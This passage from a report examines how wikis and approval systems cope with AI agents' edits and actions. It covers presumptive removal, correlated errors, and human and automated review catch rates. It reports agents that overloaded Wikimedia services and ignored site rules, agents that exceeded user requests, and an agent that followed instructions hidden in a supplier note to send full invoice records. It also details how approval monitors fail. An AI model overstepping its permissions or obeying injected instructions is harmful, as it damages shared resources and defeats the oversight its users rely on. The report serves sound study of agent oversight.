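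Some of the harm didn't involve edits. The agents made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's sites and hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. Reverting edits can't undo an outage, and rules about who may edit don't limit how much an agent reads.

The foundation asked AI companies to make their systems easy to identify so that website owners can decide how to deal with them. If every request from an OpenAI agent had carried a reliable label, the foundation could have found the edits with a simple search. The company's own network would have to add the label, since an agent that ignores a site's rules might also leave a label off.

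OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment on the findings. Greig notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico the same day that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. On a shared resource, though, volunteers do most of the clean-up, while many of the benefits go to the agent's operator.

### Making removal as cheap as creation

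Wikipedia's editors can't add reviewers at will, so they have tried to reduce the work of removing each bad page or edit. Deleting an article normally requires agreement after a seven-day discussion. A language model can write an article in a minute. If five editors each spend ten minutes checking it and commenting, they spend fifty times as long on removing it as the model spent on writing it.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete an article without discussion if a machine obviously wrote it and no person checked it, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. One sign is leftover text from a chatbot's reply, such as "Here is your article about…", which suggests that the submitter hadn't read the article.

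This catches careless users but few capable agents, which seldom leave such phrases in an article. Czarking0 and colleagues report that the August 2026 extension to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" therefore added more technical signs that administrators can rely on. The editor who closed that discussion found it less clear how the rule should apply to code, such as the templates that many pages share.

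Speedy deletion works on whole pages. It doesn't help with an agent that has added a paragraph to each of a thousand existing articles. For such cases, English Wikipedia had by June 2026 adopted a guideline on presumptive removal, under which editors may revert a user's AI-generated contributions without reviewing each one. Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* sets three requirements:

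1. Editors have blocked the user for AI use, the user is inactive (at most five article edits in the past 30 days), the user admits to using AI and agrees to the clean-up, or editors have agreed on a public noticeboard that bulk removal is appropriate.
2. If a block is still in force, nobody is appealing or discussing it, and the user has had enough time to appeal, usually about a week.
3. The edits match, in timing and pattern, other edits by the user that editors judged very likely to be AI-generated.

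If the user is the only significant author of a page, an editor can propose it for deletion. After five days without an objection, an administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the page. Every removal should come with a link to the discussion that justified it and an invitation for anyone to restore the text.

Anyone may accept that invitation, but they become responsible for the text. They have to check that the sources are reliable and support what it claims, and rewrite it where necessary. The same applies to a deleted page, which any editor can ask an administrator to restore. Ordinarily, an editor who wants to remove a plausible sentence has to find out what is wrong with it, but under this guideline, whoever wants to keep the sentence has to check it. The agent's edits took effect without approval, but once editors have removed them, a human has to review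 each one before it can return.

Under the older procedure, other editors could simply cancel a proposed deletion, as some did with Wiki Education's proposals. Now an editor who objects has to do the checking, and others can propose the same page for deletion again, which the ordinary procedure doesn't allow.

Presumptive removal helps most when one account has made thousands of edits, because a single investigation covers them all. It helps much less when the same edits are spread across a thousand accounts. At fifteen minutes each, investigating those accounts would take 250 hours before anyone removed anything. Delay also makes bulk removal harder, because the undo link often fails once other people have rewritten the same paragraphs.

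### Good edits lost in bulk removal

Reverting a user's edits without review also removes the good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many good edits there are, how much each is worth, and how long it takes to tell them from the bad ones.

Suppose checking an edit against its source takes ten reviewer-minutes, and a bad edit that stays does harm worth 30 reviewer-minutes. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every bad edit and that a revert takes no time. The table shows the average value per edit of three ways to deal with an agent's past edits.

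| Agent's past edits | Leave them all | Check each one | Remove them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bad, good ones worth 5 minutes | **+3.25** | −5.25 | 0 |
| 60% bad, good ones worth 5 minutes | −16 | −8 | **0** |
| 60% bad, good ones worth 40 minutes | −2 | **+6** | 0 |

In the second row, removing 1,000 edits is still the best choice, even though 400 good ones are lost. Saving them would take about 167 hours of checking, and together they are worth only about 33 hours. In the third row, each good edit is worth much more, perhaps because the agent was writing about a subject that no volunteer knows well, so checking is worth the effort.

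A share of 60% is plausible for unsupervised text from a language model. Wiki Education's staff checked AI-written articles and found that more than two-thirds contained sentences that the cited source didn't support. A newer agent with good instructions might do far better. Before choosing between the three options, editors could check a random sample of 50 edits, which would take a little over eight hours at ten minutes each.

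Good edits removed in bulk are still recoverable, but readers lose the material until someone restores it, and volunteers may never do so if the work is tedious. Material is most likely to stay missing from neglected articles, because few editors would notice its removal.

The worst error would be to mistakenly remove years of a person's own writing. Many volunteers treat long dashes as evidence of AI writing, according to an interview in Information Age, although Wikipedia's own style uses them. Wikipedia's editors can't impose sanctions for style alone, and the requirement for matching timing and pattern gives further protection. Edits made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are also very unlikely to be AI-generated, according to the guideline. Still, a person who has been inactive may not see the discussion in time to object, and might return to find most of their work gone. People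 whose edits are reverted tend to become less active, so such a mistake could easily drive someone away for good.

Wikipedia has a similar practice for copyright violations. Under its presumptive removal guideline, when someone has repeatedly copied text from elsewhere, editors may remove that person's other contributions without finding the source of each passage. Bulk removal is easier to justify for copied text than for AI-written text, because leaving copied text in place may break the law. An AI-written sentence may be accurate, in which case removing it only makes the article worse.

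### The same mistake in many copies

When one person misreads a table, the next person usually doesn't make the same mistake. Copies of an AI agent may all make it, because they share a model and often the same instructions. For example, German tables often use a point to separate thousands, so "1.234" means 1,234. An agent that reads the point as a decimal point will enter a number a thousand times too small, and every other copy that reads a German table will most likely do the same.

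This matters for repair capacity even if the average error rate is low. For example, 100 copies of an agent might each make 100 edits a day. Over the long run, 1% of their edits are bad, and volunteers can undo 150 edits a day. In the first row of the table, each edit goes wrong independently of the others. In the second, a shared fault spoils every edit on one day in 100, and the agents make no mistakes on the other 99 days.

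| Errors | Bad edits on a typical day | Bad edits on the worst day in 100 | Time to undo the worst day's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 100 | About 123 | Less than a day |
| Shared | 0 | 10,000 | 67 days |

Both rows average 100 bad edits a day, well below what the volunteers can handle. But with shared errors, a typical bad edit stays in place for about a month before volunteers revert it. If a second bad day comes before they have reverted the edits from the first, the delay grows.

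Shared errors can be easier to repair once someone understands them. If the agents' operator has a record of which edits used German tables, a program could revert all 10,000 at twenty a minute in a little over eight hours. It couldn't do the same for 10,000 unrelated mistakes. But a person has to notice the pattern before a program can tell which edits to revert, and the agents may have phrased the same false claim in hundreds of different ways.

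The usual ways of noticing errors may fail too. An editor who doubts a number might check another article, find the same wrong number there, and take that as confirmation. A checking program built on the same model as the agents might misread the table just as they did. When ClueBot NG went down, Wikipedia's editors could take over because they could recognise vandalism without it. They can't as easily recognise an agent's mistake when it looks right to anyone who doesn't know how German tables are written.

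Nobody appears to have measured how often copies of an agent make the same factual error on a shared resource. The DseWiki incident is the closest case, although the agents shared a behaviour rather than a misunderstanding. Willison wondered how so many agents had found the same obscure wiki and speculated that training might have taught later agents where to look, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Cornelißen describes another way for an error to spread. Later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones and could copy the answers posted on the wiki, so if an early agent had posted a wrong answer, every agent that relied on it would also have been wrong.

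An operator can limit shared errors by starting one copy before the rest, both at first and after any change to the model or its instructions. If only that copy is running on the day of the fault, it makes 100 bad edits instead of the 10,000 that all the copies would make, few enough for the volunteers to undo within a day. Someone has to check the first copy's work before the operator starts the other 99, and a day may be too short for that if only a reader of German would catch the error.

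## Whether prior approval catches the errors it is meant to catch

The comparison of expected costs assumed that reviewers catch 80% of bad actions. In experiments, people have caught from 5% to 76%, depending on what they could see and how many requests they had already answered. Approval of whole tasks is harder to assess because nobody counts the faults that approvers miss.

### Edits that wait for a reviewer

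Some language editions of Wikipedia use software called flagged revisions, which puts untrusted editors' changes in a queue. Readers see the last approved version of an article while a change waits for review. A volunteer with review rights can publish the change, revert it, or correct it and publish the result. Trusted editors skip the queue. English Wikipedia has a similar system called pending changes but uses it on a much smaller scale, for individual articles that administrators select.

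Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 Wikipedia language editions in the year before and the year after each switched on flagged revisions. They estimated each edition's trend before the switch and looked for a sudden change when it happened. They measured changes in standard deviations of each edition's own monthly figures because the editions differ enormously in size.

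| Monthly count | Change at the switch (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Bad edits visible to readers, all editors | −1.27 |
| Bad edits visible to readers, editors without accounts | −1.78 |
| All edits, editors without accounts | −0.63 |
| All edits, all editors | −0.32 (not statistically significant) |

The fall in visible bad edits is very large, but it results partly from how the study defines a bad edit. Tran and colleagues counted an edit as bad if someone reverted it, and under flagged revisions a reviewer usually reverts such edits before readers see them. A false sentence that a reviewer approves and nobody reverts counts as a good edit. The study therefore shows that the queue keeps out edits that reviewers recognise as bad, but not how many bad edits they miss. Reviewers look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes, so they would probably approve the plausible but unsupported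 sentences that Wiki Education's staff found.

Editors without accounts made fewer edits after the switch, which fits critics' expectation that such queues drive people away. According to the paper's text, this result is not significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the reported p-value, 0.003, is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the drop is probably real. First-time editors with accounts made about as many edits as before, and newcomers were only slightly less likely to return. The study could have missed changes smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Editors also showed no sign of learning from having their work reviewed, since other people reverted about the same share of it.

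The wait varies far more than these averages suggest. German Wikipedia has 19,994 users with review rights, and the median delay for an edit by someone without an account is two hours. Russian Wikipedia has 2,422 such users and a median delay of more than 13 days. When more edits arrive than people can check, a queue for approval grows just as a queue for repair does, but it also delays the good edits. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new wikis from adopting flagged revisions in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time the system required.

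Flagged revisions would hold an agent's edits for review only until its account became trusted. German Wikipedia promotes accounts automatically, and its criteria include at least 300 edits. An agent making twenty edits a minute would reach 300 in fifteen minutes, so a wiki that relied on edit counts alone would soon stop reviewing its edits.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

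A perfect reviewer would accept 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more revealing. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent is trying to do, though people may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

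Four experiments from 2026 tested directly whether people notice a bad action:

- Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.
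- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, six of which broke the user's instructions.
- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with an agent. In two of the six, its code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't reveal.

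| Experiment | Bad cases | What people saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | The command | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 in 6 | The finished code | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 in 12 | A short description of the action | 45% |
| Yan | 7 in 18 | A plain-language description of the action | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 in 12 | The user's instructions, the history and the combined effect | 76% |

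People did worst where bad requests were rarest. Far fewer than half of most real agents' requests are bad, so the higher figures are probably too optimistic. The lowest figure may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own code and had little at stake, and because Anthropic was comparing them with a product it wanted to make the default.

Anthropic's data clearly show approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the other values in the comparison between approval and reverting unchanged, a catch rate of 14% raises the harm needed to justify approval from about 74 reviewer-minutes to about 430. People who click through without reading spend less than two minutes on each request, which lowers this threshold,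 but even if reviewing took no time, it would be about 140 reviewer-minutes because good actions would still have to wait.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who missed a fault were usually sure that they hadn't, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Nearly everyone checked more than required, but many just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. After the agent had visibly failed, people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task. When a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault, they caught 1 of 11. This suggests that a single success can make people relax, but the evidence is weak because only six people were in the second group.

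Yan's results are harder to interpret, because someone who approves an action they didn't request may simply like the idea. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm, but 12 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

### Steps that look harmless on their own

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, an agent has to send an auditor only the totals from a company's invoices. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so nobody could tell from the request alone that sending the file breaks the user's instructions.

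People approved fewer forbidden requests when they saw more of the history. They approved 55% when they saw only a short description, and 32.5% when they saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log. When one statement linked the relevant events, such as that the attachment was built from full invoice records, they approved 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance. With this statement, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and people approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%.

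Presenting an agent's work better doesn't always help people judge it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows its user. The twelve people who tested the new version found errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had been reasonable.

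A person asked to approve a late step may also be looking at a sensible action based on an old mistake. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the mistake typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before the visible failure. In 72% of these runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. A reviewer could have found that evidence only by reading back through the record.

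### Turning approval off, or handing it to software

Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

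*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. All 290 reports involve damage, so they can't show how often approval prevented it.

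Software can review actions instead of people. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where people blocked 14%. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The last figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it is based on only about nine misses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

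An automated reviewer that refers doubtful actions to a person is still limited by that person's judgment. In one of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People then approved those seven 46% of the time.

### Bots that revert one another

When the Bot Approvals Group considers a new task, it can ask whether the task conflicts with what other bots are doing. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues nevertheless concluded in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) that Wikipedia's bots were working against each other on a large scale. They counted how often one bot undid another's edit, using all edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted each other an average of three times. Within pairs of editors tracked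 over time, bots reverted each other more slowly than people did, but the reverts went back and forth more evenly, sometimes for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

The averages exaggerate the difference, because bots make far more edits than people. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the conflict came from bots that maintained links between language editions, so the researchers believed it had ended once Wikidata took over those links in 2013.

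Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis for seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and found 924,945 reverts between bots. They also read individual cases, along with the bots' approval requests and the surrounding discussions, which the first study had not done. They used what they learned to sort the remaining reverts by the bots' edit summaries.

Much of the apparent conflict between bots was cleanup after human edits. For example, several alternative titles redirect to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. If an editor renames the article, a bot updates the redirects to match. If another editor changes the name back, a second bot restores the old redirects, which looks like a revert of the first bot. Both bots are following the same rule, and the disagreement about the title is between the editors.

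| Reverts between bots in articles, seven editions | Figure |
|---|---|
| Median time between the edit and its revert | 62 days |
| Reverts that the other bot didn't answer | 93.9% |
| Reverts that came from maintaining links and redirects | 95.8% |
| Real conflicts, highest estimate | 4% |
| Real conflicts, likely share | About 0.5% |

Geiger and Halfaker's account is more convincing because they checked what the bots were doing. But their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they include the huge numbers of old links that Addbot and other bots removed after 2013. This makes the share of routine work larger than it would have been in 2010. Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which gave them expert knowledge of the site but perhaps a favourable view of it.

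Neither study measures how well the Bot Approvals Group catches errors. Both examine bots reverting each other, so they would miss a bot that added the same false statement to a thousand articles if no other bot reverted it. Geiger and Halfaker found some faults that approval hadn't prevented. Administrators blocked one approved bot after it malfunctioned and made a mass of unnecessary edits. Another, Cyberbot II, had a bug that made it remove references in edits labelled as rescuing them. Editors had already noticed and settled every real conflict the researchers found, usually quickly.

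### Whether a trial predicts later behaviour

A short trial of a bot's edits can easily miss a rare fault. If a bot spoils one edit in 1,000 at random, a trial of 50 edits has about a 5% chance of including a bad one. The trial would need about 3,000 edits to have a 95% chance of including one. The bot would spoil about ten edits over a full task of 10,000.

With a fixed script, approvers can make up for this by reading the code, working out which unusual articles might cause trouble, and adding those to the trial. A script that handles an article correctly once will handle the same article correctly every time.

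An AI agent may not treat the same case consistently. Yan had a language model label software tools ten times each by what they do, such as deleting or sending something. The ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels between runs. Yan deliberately picked difficult tools, so half isn't a typical rate. Still, one correct result on a hard case is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

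The agent can also change after the trial if its operator swaps the model or rewords the prompt. Even an unchanged agent can behave differently when it gets new inputs. The invoice agent, for example, might have passed a trial on fifty supplier notes because none contained hidden instructions.

An operator can make a trial more useful by keeping the model version fixed, if the provider allows it, and by choosing trial cases at random from the full list of pages. After any change, the operator can rerun the agent on the same cases and compare the results. This comparison will reveal a fault only if one of those cases triggers it, so someone also has to keep checking samples of the agent's real work.

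### An approved action with an unapproved result

Even if a person reads a request carefully and is right to approve it, the result may differ from what they approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent that has permission to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The update sets off a trigger, a rule that the database runs automatically when certain records change, and the trigger creates a notification. The database reports success, and the agent moves on to its next task. Nobody approved the notification, and neither the request nor the success message mentions it.

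Approval can also go out of date. If the company blocks the supplier after someone approves the payment but before the agent makes it, the approval no longer reflects what the company wants. Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, therefore ties each approval to the current state of the task and lets the agent use it only once. It handles the invoice as follows:

1. The company's application specifies which changes may remain in the database. Here, that is one change to the invoice and nothing else.
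2. The system checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it can't, the command doesn't run.
3. The command runs inside a transaction, so the database can still undo everything.
4. The system lists the changes that the command caused, including those made by triggers, and compares them with the specification.
5. If they match, the database keeps them. If they don't, it undoes them all, and a saved record stops later tasks from treating the payment as done.

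Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks, with the permitted results worked out separately before each run. They combined the tasks with various faults to make 39 task-fault combinations and ran each three times. EffectMatch rejected the wrong result every time and blocked no fault-free runs. This is a good result for known kinds of fault in databases that the researchers controlled, but the test didn't measure how often a company's own systems produce side effects that EffectMatch can't observe.

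The comparison is only as precise as the specification. In the invoice example, the system compares the type of change, the table and the number of changes. This detects the extra notification but would miss an update to invoice 4712 instead of 4711. Zhang and colleagues also describe a stricter setting that checks individual records and values. An outside payment service may not provide a transaction to hold open, in which case the system can only stop later tasks after something has gone wrong.

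Outcome checking would be hard to use for most of an agent's writing on a wiki. A program can check that an edit changed only the intended paragraph, but nobody can specify the right wording in advance without writing the paragraph themselves. Checking the result against what was approved would also miss the approver's own mistakes, such as accepting a dose of 400 mg that should have been 40 mg.

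### Less scrutiny after approval

Mistakes that get past the Bot Approvals Group may last longer than they would have without approval, because Wikipedia's list of recent changes hides approved bots' edits by default. Wikipedia's bot policy also lets these bots edit faster than bots without a bot flag, whose edits appear in editors' watchlists.

Whether approval still reduces harm depends on how many bad edits reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, each bad edit they miss would have to do five times as much harm as before to cancel out the benefit. If they catch 14%, about 16% more harm per missed edit is enough. An approval step where people approve edits without checking them could therefore leave a wiki worse off, even if approving took no time or effort. The bot policy's figures don't show how much longer approved bots' mistakes last, so nobody can say which case applies to Wikipedia.

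People may also check requests less carefully after writing their own rules. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and decided on every action individually. Writing rules may have made people feel the assistant was already under control. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, and the two groups didn't see exactly the same requests, so the difference may have other causes.

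Supporters of approval reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose, since it also identifies an operator who must repair any damage. Geiger and Halfaker argue that it makes little sense to study a bot apart from its operator. When a bug brought one bot into conflict with another, its developer fixed the bug soon after hearing about it. The volunteers who cleaned up after the agents on DseWiki had no such person to contact.

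This is a strong argument for knowing who runs an agent, but that doesn't require examining the agent's work first. A wiki could get much of the same benefit from a register of operators with working contact details and a way to stop each agent, which would take far less work than reviewing every task. An approval process also gives operators a reason to respond, because they could lose permission. In either case, the operator can repair only the damage that someone reports, and hiding an approved bot's edits leaves fewer people to report it.
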